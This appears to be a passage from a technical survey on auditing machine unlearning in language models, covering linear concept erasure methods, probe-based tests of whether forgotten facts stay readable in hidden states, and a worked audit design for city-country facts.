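By this measure, constraining one direction is 6.6 times as efficient as the best full-vector penalty. The loss of 0.055 nats makes the right words in other text about 5% less likely, while a loss of 0.532 nats makes them 41% less likely.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the ratio's denominator is only 0.055, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. With a different set of ordinary text, the loss was 0.121 nats and the ratio 26.9. On Mistral-7B, a model about a hundred times larger, the ratio was only 3.6, and there was no full-vector run to compare it with. The full-vector penalty also suppressed more recall at every setting, and the last bit of suppression may do the most harm to predictions on ordinary text.

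A variant that aligns the average over all tokens allows a fairer comparison. It suppressed 4.84 nats, about as much as the best full-vector penalty, but did 0.324 nats more collateral damage than the last-token version. Its total damage was therefore roughly 0.4 nats, and its ratio of suppression to damage was about 12. Constraining one direction still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

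For facts, the constraint would also have to cover more directions, because separating 15 countries can take up to 14, whereas one is enough to separate memorised from unmemorised text. Another probe could still use a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. The main lesson for RLCP is that the harm done to the model by hiding a fact depends on how much of the hidden state the training disturbs. Peng and colleagues did not measure that disturbance.

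### The choices and their risks

| Choice | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late layer, last token | The gradient reaches most layers, and the answer is usually complete | Late layers cancel the signal while early weights keep the link |
| Early layer, subject token | Acts where the model enriches the subject | Damages other answers about the same subject |
| Same layer for every fact | Simple and cheap | Answers form at different depths |
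| Several layers | Makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the signal | More memory, time and side effects |
| Linear probe | Easy to train to its best accuracy | Pushes in few directions |
| Two-layer probe or text decoder | Finds information in more forms | With few examples, learns the facts itself |
| Average over tokens | Covers signals at several positions | Spreads changes to unrelated words |
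| One direction per layer | Disturbs the model least | Leaves copies of the signal in other directions |

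## What "linearly undecodable" guarantees and what it leaves open

Peng and colleagues call the unlearned facts linearly undecodable because a probe at layer 20 scored no better than chance, but one failed probe does not rule out a better one. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than guessing the same probabilities for every prompt if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. If the classes are France and Germany, for example, the average state over prompts about French cities must equal the average over prompts about German cities.

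The theorem covers any loss that is convex in the probe's scores, such as cross-entropy. A convex function curves upwards, so the average of its values at several points is never below its value at the average of those points.

### Why equal averages are the exact condition

Suppose first that the averages are equal, and take any linear probe.

1. Within each class, the probe's average loss is at least the loss at its average scores, because the loss is convex.
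2. The scores are weighted sums, so a class's average scores are the scores of its average hidden state.
3. All classes share that average state, so they all get the same scores there.
4. A constant guess with those scores therefore does at least as well as the probe.

Now suppose that the averages differ. The best constant guess is a probe whose weights are all zero and whose constants give each class *c* its frequency P(c). For cross-entropy, the gradient for the weights of class *c* at this point is

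P(c) · (overall average state − average state of class c)

If any class average differs from the overall average, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step against it lowers the probe's loss.

The same expression, with its sign flipped, is the covariance between the hidden state and a label that is 1 for class *c* and 0 otherwise. Equal class averages are therefore equivalent to zero covariance between state and label. This can be checked without training a probe, by comparing the class averages on new prompts with the averages under shuffled labels.

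With one prompt for each country in Peng and colleagues' 15 facts, each class average is the single hidden state in that class. The theorem's condition of equal class averages would therefore require 15 identical hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues' proof nearly rules out. The theorem is useful only with many prompts per country.

### Four points that defeat a linear probe

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, with these values:

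- French cities: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- German cities: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both averages are (0, 0), so the best linear probe always gives each country a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Yet the product *x* · *y* is 1 for every French city and −1 for every German one.

A probe can still beat chance accuracy when the averages are equal. One that answers "France" whenever *x* + *y* − 1 is positive gets three of the four points right. If the sigmoid function converts this score into a probability, the probe's loss is 1.00, worse than the constant guess, because it gives the wrong answer a high probability at (−1, −1). Ordinary training minimises the loss, so it would not produce this probe, but someone searching for high accuracy could find it.

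A fact can be linearly undecodable after layer 20 and perfectly linearly decodable after layer 21, because a later layer can make the signal linear again. Each unit in Qwen2.5's MLP layers applies the function SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) to one weighted sum of the state and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. A unit that computes SiLU(x) · y outputs 0.73 and 0.27 for the French cities and −0.73 and −0.27 for the German ones, so the sign of its output separates the two groups.

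Even the rescaling before each layer can make information linearly decodable again. Suppose each state has one coordinate, with values 2, −1 and −1 for three French cities and −2, 1 and 1 for three German ones. Both averages are 0. Rescaling every state to length 1 changes the French average to −1/3 and the German one to 1/3. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the states right after the rescaling.

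The four points also show how a fact can stay readable within a subgroup. If *x* is 1 for statements and −1 for questions, a probe fitted only to statements can read the country from *y*. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, warned that gender could be unreadable from hidden states across a whole data set but still readable among, say, nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this kind of leakage in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

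They also describe a signal that no probe of any kind could read from one state alone. If a model stored a fact this way, the state at "Paris" might hold a random key, 1 or −1, while the state at "in" held 1 if the key matched the country's code and −1 if it didn't. The state at "in" would then be statistically independent of the country, but an attention layer that combined the two states could recover the country.

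Nobody has shown that unlearning produces codes this neat. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would store the information nonlinearly instead.

### Three ways to make the averages equal

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE hide a property from linear probes by editing a trained model's hidden states, without changing its weights.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes from every state the directions the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no probe is more accurate than always guessing the most common class. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

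INLP often needs many rounds because the direction a probe uses usually differs from the direction in which the averages differ. Suppose the French average exceeds the German one by (1, 0), and within each country both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The second coordinate carries no information about the country on its own, but it helps the probe cancel noise in the first, so the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.5). Deleting that direction still leaves a difference of (0.2, 0.4) between the averages. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension and all the information in it. Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead would have made the averages equal in one round.

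This simpler approach also works on real data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

R-LACE treats the problem as a game. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set a probe θ against a projection P that may delete at most *k* directions:

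min over θ, max over P:  loss of the probe θ on the edited states P · h

This game resembles gradient reversal, except that the probe's opponent can only delete directions from fixed states. When the probe predicts a number and the loss is squared error, the exact solution is to delete the direction of the covariance between the states and that number. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" found no such formula for classification, so its method, R-LACE, enlarges the set of allowed edits to a convex one and alternates gradient steps for the two players. In the paper's experiments on gender, deleting one direction was enough.

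LEACE finds the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, measured by the mean squared change to the states. For two classes, let *d* be the difference between the class averages, *m* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the states. The formula then simplifies to

w = Σ⁻¹ · d
edited h = h − d · [w·(h − m)] / [w·d]

Here *w* is the direction that the best least-squares probe reads, and *d* is the direction in which the edit moves the state. In the example with correlated coordinates, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second. This removes the difference between the countries but keeps the variation that the two coordinates share. If both countries are equally common, the mean squared change is 1.00, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to a constant.

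The difference is much larger in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, so for 15 countries it would delete at most 14.

| Method | What it changes | When the averages become equal |
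|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes the directions each new probe reads | After enough rounds, often with much else lost |
| R-LACE | Deletes up to *k* directions chosen in a game against a probe | At the solution of the game, which it approximates for classification |
| LEACE | Subtracts the differences between averages | Immediately, by formula |
| Gradient reversal | Adjusts the model's weights | Only if training reaches its ideal end state |

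LEACE's guarantee covers the states used to compute the edit. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference that remains on new data is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of states used. With 896 dimensions and 750 states (15 facts in 50 wordings each), that ratio is 1.2. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 90,000 states. They also point out that a fully trained linear probe must score at chance on the states used for the edit, so only a test on new states is informative.

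The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. An edit at one layer changes what every later layer receives, so edits computed separately on the original model may fail when combined. Belrose and colleagues instead work from the first layer to the last, computing each edit with the earlier ones applied. Even then, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edits, so LEACE alone can only suppress a fact.

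### Why gradient reversal comes without a guarantee

Gradient reversal does change the weights, but nothing ensures that its training ends with equal averages. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues used it while fine-tuning BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. The training probe's accuracy on gender ended close to chance, but a new probe predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for a model fine-tuned without reversal. Using R-LACE to delete a single direction in the model trained without reversal lowered the accuracy to 54.6%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the more common gender.

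Even perfect training against a linear probe would stop once the average hidden state is the same for each class. The fully trained probe then gives the same output for every hidden state, so changing the state doesn't affect the probe's loss, and the gradient sent back to the model is zero. If the states reach the four-point arrangement, training against the linear probe won't remove the signal that remains. A nonlinear probe would still send back a gradient there.

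### When the probe relies on the wrong features

A probe that predicts the country correctly may be using features other than those that represent the country. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on other features even when the features of the concept being probed are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the country, and the second is 1 for large cities and −1 for small ones:

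- French cities: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- German cities: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

Size is unrelated to country here, since each country has one large city and one small one. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four cities correctly, and its margin, the distance from its dividing line to the nearest point, is 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, with a larger margin of 1.41. Training that maximises the margin therefore selects the second probe, and cross-entropy training on data like these approaches the same solution if it runs long enough. The second probe uses size because size happens to agree with country for the two cities that are hardest to classify.

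If INLP now deletes the direction this probe reads, the states become

- French cities: (0, 0) and (2, −2)
- German cities: (0, 0) and (−2, 2)

Before the deletion, the second coordinate averaged 0 in both countries. It now averages −1 for France and 1 for Germany, so the deletion has spread information about the country into the coordinate for size. It has also given the large French city and the small German one the same coordinates. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first round of INLP can cause this sort of damage in general, and that enough rounds can reduce every state to zero.

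The experiments tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature, so a good method should have left them unchanged. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the feature to remove was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever such words were correlated with contradictions in the data, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing.

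LEACE would avoid the mistake in the example because it uses the averages instead of a trained probe. But if French cities in the data were larger on average, LEACE would also remove the difference in size. He and colleagues prove that, for two classes, this conflict is unavoidable when the unwanted property is correlated with something the model should still represent. An edit that hides the property from linear probes across the whole data set must either erase the linear signal for the useful information or leave the property readable within groups.

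Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for training against a probe. The probe can be equally accurate on a model that keeps features of the unwanted concept and on one that has lost them. The model that keeps them can also have a larger margin on its main task, so training may produce that model instead. Their proof assumes two classes, fixed hidden states with a trainable linear layer on top, and training that maximises the margin. RLCP meets none of these assumptions exactly.

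The problem also appeared in their experiments, which did not rely on these assumptions. Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation words. On two tasks with tweets, it did not significantly reduce the use of the author's gender or race. It also made a contradiction classifier that had ignored negation words start using them.

The risk is greater for facts because a city's country correlates with many of its other attributes, such as its language and the spelling of its name. A probe may rely on any of these, and training against the probe can then damage the model's representation of them while leaving the country encoded.

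### A silent output with a full hidden state

The theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues shows how a fact can stay in the last hidden state while the output reveals nothing about it.

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to produce a score for each word. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden state in some direction *v* adds the same amount to every score, the model can store information along *v* without affecting its output probabilities.

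Let ε measure how far the output layer is from this ideal. A unit step along *v* changes every score by the same amount, give or take ε. Let μ(S) be the average position along *v* for a fact S, and let τ² be the variance of the noise around it. The theorem's two bounds are

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ · ln(1 + N(μ(S)) / τ²)
information about S in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² · variance of μ(S)

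Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ(S) is normally distributed. If that variance is 99, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 2.30 nats of information about the fact, the amount needed to identify one of ten equally likely countries, while the output reveals at most 0.01 nats.

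The theorem covers only the output layer and a single predicted token. It assumes that the noise along *v* is normally distributed, and that this noise and the rest of the hidden state are independent of both the prompt and the fact. The independence assumption is an idealisation, because a model computes its hidden state from the prompt.

Neither bound is informative for a list of 15 countries. The first guarantees nothing because the entropy power of a finite list is zero. The second measures what the output adds once the prompt is known. Since "Paris is located in" already determines the country, even a model that answers "France" reveals nothing by this measure.

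If the 15 countries sit 10 units apart along *v*, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, a reader that picks the nearest position will be wrong less than once in a million times, even though the output is the same whichever country the state encodes. A direction with ε of exactly zero is unlikely to exist by chance in Qwen2.5-0.5B, since the 896 numbers in *v* would have to shift 151,936 scores equally, but unlearning that trains only on the output could move the model towards having one.

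### What would follow from equal averages at layer 20

If tests on many new prompts showed that all countries have the same average hidden state at "in" after layer 20, no linear probe there could use the state to lower its expected loss when predicting the country on prompts of that kind. The same would hold for anything the country determines, such as the continent, because a continent's average is a weighted average of its countries' averages.

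A linear probe could still succeed on a single wording, at another layer or at the token "Paris", and a nonlinear probe could succeed on the same states. Equal averages also would not show that the model has stopped answering "France" or that its weights no longer link Paris to France.

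## Testing with new probes: is the fact still readable?

A fresh probe is a classifier trained after unlearning, with the model frozen. It can detect information that the training probe missed. But it can also succeed by learning the facts itself, or fail on facts the model still encodes, so its accuracy means little without further checks.

### Fit the probe after training has ended

The training probe's accuracy shows only how well the model has learned to defeat that probe. A new classifier of the same design can still read an attribute that the training classifier no longer can. Elazar and Goldberg found this with tweets in all four of their settings. The training classifier's accuracy ended between 49% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%, and the new classifier's was higher each time.

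| Main task of the network | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no reversal | New classifier, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For age, the new classifier's lead over chance fell only from 9.4 to 7.3 points, even though almost no information about age seemed to be left when measured with the training classifier alone.

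Elazar and Goldberg also found that the network had not fully removed the information even from its training tweets. New classifiers fitted and tested entirely within those tweets still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the classifier for race and sentiment scored 59.7%, higher than before. An audit that reuses the unlearning prompts may therefore underestimate what is left.

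### Score it on new examples

A new probe's success can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on gender and age, then tested the new classifiers on text from other collections.

| Test data | Gender, no reversal | Gender, after reversal | Age, no reversal | Age, after reversal |
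|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, same collection | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another Twitter collection | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Most of the leakage disappeared on new data. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned correlations specific to one dataset. For instance, a word like "bling" might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.

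The columns for the network trained without reversal matter most for unlearning. Nobody had trained that network to hide age, yet a classifier that scored 67.9% on tweets from its own collection scored about 51% on all the other data. Chance accuracy on new data is therefore evidence of removal only if the same test beats chance on the original model. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where Elazar and Goldberg had found the most leakage, and they don't dispute that reversal can leave information behind.

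Rupa and Andy describe a probe that failed on text that a model had memorised. They fitted the probe to texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, then tested it on a string they had fine-tuned the model to memorise. The model gave each token of the string a probability of about 99%. The probe scored 50.0% at every depth but one, where it scored 52.1%.

Tests of a probe for facts about cities must include both new wordings and new cities. A new wording about Paris tests whether the probe depends on the phrasing, and a new city tests whether the probe has merely memorized the facts instead of reading them from the model.

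### Compare it with shuffled labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang tried their random-label control on ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's tag from 45 part-of-speech tags, first with the real tags and then with random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
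| Two layers, 1,000 units in the middle | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two layers, 10 units in the middle | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the middle layer did. A two-layer probe used in an audit should therefore have a small middle layer.

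Testing on new cities changes the purpose of this control. If an auditor shuffles the countries among the cities, a probe of any size should score at chance on cities it has not seen, because nothing it learns from the shuffled pairs applies to them. The control then shows how high scores can get by chance in this audit, and it exposes mistakes such as the same city appearing in both the training and test sets.

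*Refit the Probe* (2026) runs this control by shuffling the labels of whole sequences ten times and fitting probes of the same size with the same amount of training. On a task with a baseline of 50%, the shuffled probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%. An audit of city facts should likewise shuffle by city, so that every prompt about Lyon gets the same false country. If each prompt got its own random country, the probe could not memorise a consistent label for Lyon, and the control would be too easy to beat. The audit must also shuffle the labels used for fitting. Barrett and colleagues appear to have shuffled only the test labels, and any classifier scores about 50% on those, whatever it has learned.

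The difference between a probe's scores on real and shuffled labels can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe, because the probe should then get the same score on any hidden states. Each random tag is tied to a particular word, and words are easier to identify from some hidden states than from others.

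Unlearning could hide which city the prompt names. A probe tested on familiar cities would then do worse on both real and shuffled countries, and the difference between the two scores may hardly change, so an audit should report both.

Shuffling also doesn't account for clues in the names. Many French place names end in "-ville" and many German ones in "-burg", so a probe could guess the country of a new city from its spelling. Probing an untrained network helps to measure such clues. Rupa and Andy measured how much better a probe distinguished memorised texts from paraphrases than one set of paraphrases from another. The lead was 32 points in Pythia-70M and 19 points in a copy with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. The two models differed most in the later layers, and by the last layer the lead had disappeared in the untrained copy but was still 24 points in the trained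 model.

### Check which way the answers point

Most of Rupa and Andy's tests on Pythia-70M used seven memorised texts, such as the openings of software licences, each paired with a paraphrase. They fitted a linear probe on six pairs, tested it on the seventh and repeated this until every pair had been left out once. They ran this test after several unlearning methods, including NPO (a tempered form of gradient ascent) and refusal training (which teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know). The last row of the table is their own method, probe-geometry alignment, which shrinks the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along one direction per layer.

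| Method | Recall suppressed (nats per token) | Capability kept | Probe at the last layer, sign-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 92.9% |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 92.9% |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 85.7% |
| Refusal training | 1.05 | 79.4% | 92.9% |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 88.6% | 100% |

The last figure began as 0%. After alignment, a fresh probe put every left-out text in the wrong class, so flipping its answers makes them all right. Someone who reported the raw accuracy would have announced complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend the sign-corrected accuracy, which for a raw accuracy *a* is

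corrected accuracy = max(a, 1 − a)

Elazar and Goldberg had also noted that, for their two-class attributes, a score below 50% is as informative as one above it.

The correction also raises the scores of probes that guess at random. Their average after correction is 65.6% on seven texts and 57.2% on thirty. Rupa and Andy therefore shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best corrected score over five layers each time. The 95th percentile was 92.9%, the same as the probe's score at the last layer before any unlearning. A threshold for a single layer would be lower, but they don't give one. The table shows that the four existing methods barely changed the probe's score, but this is weak evidence that the memory remained, because the test used only seven texts.

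#### Why a probe can be wrong every time

The 0% may be partly an artefact of leaving one text out. If several numbers add up to zero, the sum of all but one has the opposite sign to the one left out. For example, if three memorised texts differ from their paraphrases by 3, −1 and −2 along some direction, leaving out the first text gives a sum of −3.

- Leaving out 3, the others average −1.5, so a probe fitted to them expects memorised texts on the negative side.
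- Leaving out −1, the others average +0.5, so the probe expects them on the positive side.
- Leaving out −2, the others average +1, so the probe again expects them on the positive side.

The probe is wrong all three times, although the texts share no signal. Its errors show only that training has balanced the group. Flipping the probe's answers makes them correct for these three texts, just as the last number in a set can be worked out from the others if they are all known to add up to zero. Flipping should not work for a fourth text that wasn't used in training.

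Alignment pushes differences towards this kind of balance, and Rupa and Andy apparently tested the same texts they had aligned. Raw accuracy fell below 50% on all four models they tried, to between 6.1% and 41.7%, as we would expect if balancing were the cause. Testing on memorised texts from outside the aligned set would show whether a flipped probe still detects anything general about memorisation.

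#### A comparison with a model that never memorised

The paper's strongest evidence that changing a model's output can leave its hidden states intact comes from a tiny model with about 810,000 weights and nine memorised strings. Training it to imitate the output of a second model that had never memorised the strings cut their probability from 0.98 to at most about 0.00003. A probe still scored 92.2% on the imitator, compared with 66.1% at the best layer of the second model. MEMIT, which edits the weights directly, suppressed the strings almost as well, and the probe still scored 100%. This test is more convincing than the one on Pythia because the second model shows what a probe scores when the strings were never memorised.

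### The same check with fifteen countries

The formula for corrected accuracy works only with two classes, where knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. With 15 countries, ruling out one leaves 14 possibilities. The formula would turn the 6.7% that Peng and colleagues report for RLCP into 93.3%, which happens to be the original model's score. But a probe that always answers "France" also gets 6.7%, and its answers contain no information about the right country.

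How much a probe's wrong answers reveal about the correct country depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Identifying one of 15 equally common countries takes ln 15, or 2.71 nats, of information. A probe that is always wrong but otherwise random provides ln(15/14), or 0.07 nats. A probe that consistently gives a different wrong answer for each country, such as "Germany" for every French city and "Peru" for every German city, provides all 2.71 nats with 0% accuracy.

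An auditor can detect this by counting how often the probe gives each answer for each true country. The auditor uses half of the test cities to find which country each answer usually stands for, then translates the answers for the other half and scores the translations. If accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, the countries were readable all along, but the probe gave them the wrong names.

Renaming the probe's answers doesn't work as a test with one prompt per country, because 15 different answers to 15 prompts can always be renamed so that all 15 are right. Peng and colleagues' result of one right answer out of 15 could come from a probe that always gives the same answer, or from one that gives 15 different answers but matches 14 of them to the wrong countries. Publishing the 15 answers would show which it was.

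### Try other layers, tokens and readers

Training a model against one probe may leave the fact readable with another. Rupa and Andy aligned only the state at the last token, then fitted new probes to the average state over all tokens. A linear probe scored 91.4% to 95.5% at depths three to five, and the best of eight kinds of classifier reached 97.9%.

They then aligned the averaged states instead. At depth three, a fresh linear probe fell to 54.8%, below the 65.6% that guessing gives after sign correction. The best nonlinear classifier still reached 78.9% there, and the linear probe returned to 92.9% at the deepest layer. These results don't prove that information remained, because the shuffled-label threshold for the best layer was also 92.9%, and picking the best of eight classifiers raises the score that chance can produce. But they do show that a chance-level score from one probe at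 one depth is not enough to certify erasure.

An audit needs both linear and more flexible probes, because neither kind always performs better. In *Refit the Probe*, a two-layer probe slightly outperformed a linear one on some models, by 96.9% to 96.1% in one case, but generally did worse on others.

Reading hidden states with the model's own output matrix avoids the problem of a probe learning the facts itself, because there are no new weights to train. Patil and colleagues used this method to recover over a third of deleted facts from intermediate hidden states within 20 guesses. Their defence against it worked less well against attacks it was not designed for, such as rephrased questions.

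Allowing twenty guesses would be too lenient when the answer is a country. The prompt "Paris is located in" makes country names likely in general, and there are only about 200 of them, so France would often be among the twenty by luck. A better measure is France's rank among all country names, compared with its rank after prompts about other cities.

Unlearning methods that train the weights also seem to leave facts in the model's middle layers. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on models with 1.3 and 7 billion weights. They found that unlearned models tended to retain the target facts in these layers and could still recall reworded answers. They regard these as the two reasons forgetting so often fails to extend beyond the exact question used in training.

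Wang and colleagues' questions are a useful template for audit prompts. To test whether a model has forgotten that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles, they also ask about "Charles Philip Arthur George", reverse the question to ask for William's father, and ask when Charles's son has his birthday. For Paris, the equivalents would be "The City of Light is located in", a request for cities in France, and a question about the national anthem of the country Paris belongs to.

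### Let the probe write its answer

A probe that chooses from a list can miss information that a model could put into words. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore fitted a decoder at each layer to turn hidden states into free text. Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. They trained it to produce the answers on 80% of the forget set, excluding the questions from the loss, and tested it on the other 20%. Training ran for at most 50 passes and stopped once three passes brought no improvement.

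The tests used three benchmarks. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, split into 320 for fitting and 80 for testing. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. MUSE-News has 100 news articles that the model should no longer be able to continue word for word, and 100 questions about the news. The score was the overlap in wording. WMDP-Bio tests dangerous knowledge of biology. Its multiple-choice questions were turned into open ones, and a language model graded how much dangerous knowledge each answer revealed.

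| Test | Model | Methods | Output score before and after unlearning | What the decoders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU questions | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, a simpler NPO variant, RMU | 26.7, then 15.6 to 18.6 | More than the output for almost all methods |
| Continuing news articles | LLaMA2-7B | Five, including NPO and gradient ascent | 56.3, then 0.0 to 22.5 | Much of the original wording, at several layers |
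| Questions about the news | LLaMA2-7B | The same five | 63.7, then 38.7 to 53.4 | More than the output in the final layers |
| Questions about dangerous biology | Zephyr-7B | Four, including NPO and RMU | Nearly zero after three of the four | A substantial amount of dangerous content |

One question was what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer was 2005. After three of the methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 produced "2005" in all three cases. After PARS, which trains a model against such decoders, the layer 28 decoder produced irrelevant text about Silicon Valley.

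The pattern is convincing, but it is less clear how much of each score reflects the model's knowledge. A decoder has over a hundred million weights, and TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions at random, most test questions are about authors whose other answers the decoder has already learned. An answer that gives an author's birthplace may help with a test question about the author's background. Leaving whole authors out of the decoder's training data would prevent this.

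They compare the unlearned models with the original, but they report no decoder results for a model that never saw the forget set. Those results would show how much a decoder can get right from the question alone. This matters most for the news articles, because any fluent continuation shares some words with the real one.

For city facts, a decoder would mainly help show what has replaced the right answer. A classifier over ten countries can only output one of the ten, while a decoder could output "Europe" or "a city", or give the same country for every prompt.

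### A worked audit for city-country facts

Nobody appears to have run a full probe audit on RLCP. A good one would need a larger set of facts than the original 15, with many cities in each country.

An auditor can run this test with ten countries and 30 cities in each. The original model must name the right country for every city in several wordings, because otherwise there is nothing to unlearn. Qwen2.5-0.5B may not do this correctly for all 300 cities, in which case the auditor needs fewer cities or a larger model. The auditor assigns 15 cities per country to be forgotten and the other 15 to be retained. Each city appears in eight wordings, five for fitting probes and three for scoring them.

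The audit then goes as follows.

1. Freeze the unlearned model and run all 2,400 prompts. Save the hidden state after each of the 24 layers at two tokens, the end of the city's name and the last word of the prompt. This is about 103 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes.
2. Rescale the states to a common spread, using only the prompts for fitting. Otherwise a probe may fail simply because unlearning has squeezed the states close together.
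3. Fit a probe on the retained cities and score it on the forgotten ones. Call this the transfer probe. It succeeds if the model still encodes the forgotten cities' countries in the way it encodes the others.
4. Fit another probe on 12 forgotten cities per country, score it on the other three, and rotate until every city has been left out once. Call this the within-set probe. It can find the countries even if unlearning has moved them to new directions.
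5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at every layer, for each token alone and for both together, with a linear probe and a small two-layer one. Also apply the model's own output matrix, which needs no fitting.
6. Fit a probe that names the city, using five wordings and testing on the other three. This shows whether the model has lost the country or the whole city.
7. Run the same tests on the original model and on an untrained copy of the network.

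The forgotten set has 150 cities. Random guessing gets 15 right on average, and it gets more than 21 right less than 5% of the time. Each city counts only once here, because three wordings of the same fact about Lyon are not three independent tests.

With 24 layers, three choices of token and two kinds of probe, the transfer test alone uses 144 probes. About seven of them would pass a 5% threshold by luck. The auditor should therefore shuffle the countries among the cities, refit all the probes and record the best score, then repeat this about 200 times. The best score with the real pairings counts only if it beats 95% of the best scores from the shuffles.

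#### Allowing for clues in the names

Spelling can lift a score above chance even if the model has forgotten every country. Suppose that the transfer probe gets 85% on the original model, 25% on the untrained copy and 40% on the unlearned model. A rough measure of what remains readable is

(40 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 25%

This estimate is probably too high, because a trained model knows much more than an untrained one about what French names look like and could guess the country of a French town it had never seen. A model that has learned everything except the forgotten cities would be a better baseline, but making one for real cities would take a lot of compute.

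To solve this, the auditor invents 300 city names, assigns them to countries at random so that the names give no clue to the country, and fine-tunes one copy of the model on all of them and another on only the retained half. The second copy has never learned the forgotten cities, so the transfer probe should score about 10% on it. If the probe scores higher on the unlearned model, by more than chance would explain, then unlearning left something behind.

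Testing on an invented fact can't replace testing on a real one, however. Rupa and Andy's probe for naturally memorised text failed on a string added by fine-tuning. A model may therefore store the two kinds of text differently, so both tests are worth running.

#### Reading the results

| Result for the forgotten cities | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The probes fail on the original model too | The audit cannot detect these facts, so it gives no evidence of forgetting |
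| Transfer and within-set probes both succeed | The model still encodes the countries; if it no longer gives them as answers, only its output has changed |
| The transfer probe fails and the within-set probe succeeds | Unlearning moved the countries to new directions |
| The within-set probe scores well below 10% | The country averages may be balanced, or the labels swapped |
| All probes fail at layer 20, and some succeed elsewhere | Unlearning hid the countries only where it was trained to |
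| Linear probes fail and a two-layer probe succeeds | The countries are linearly undecodable but still encoded |
| The country and city probes both fail | The model has lost track of which city the prompt names, so its other answers about the city are at risk |
| Every country probe fails, the city probe succeeds, and retained cities are unaffected | None of these readers can find the countries, and the damage is limited |

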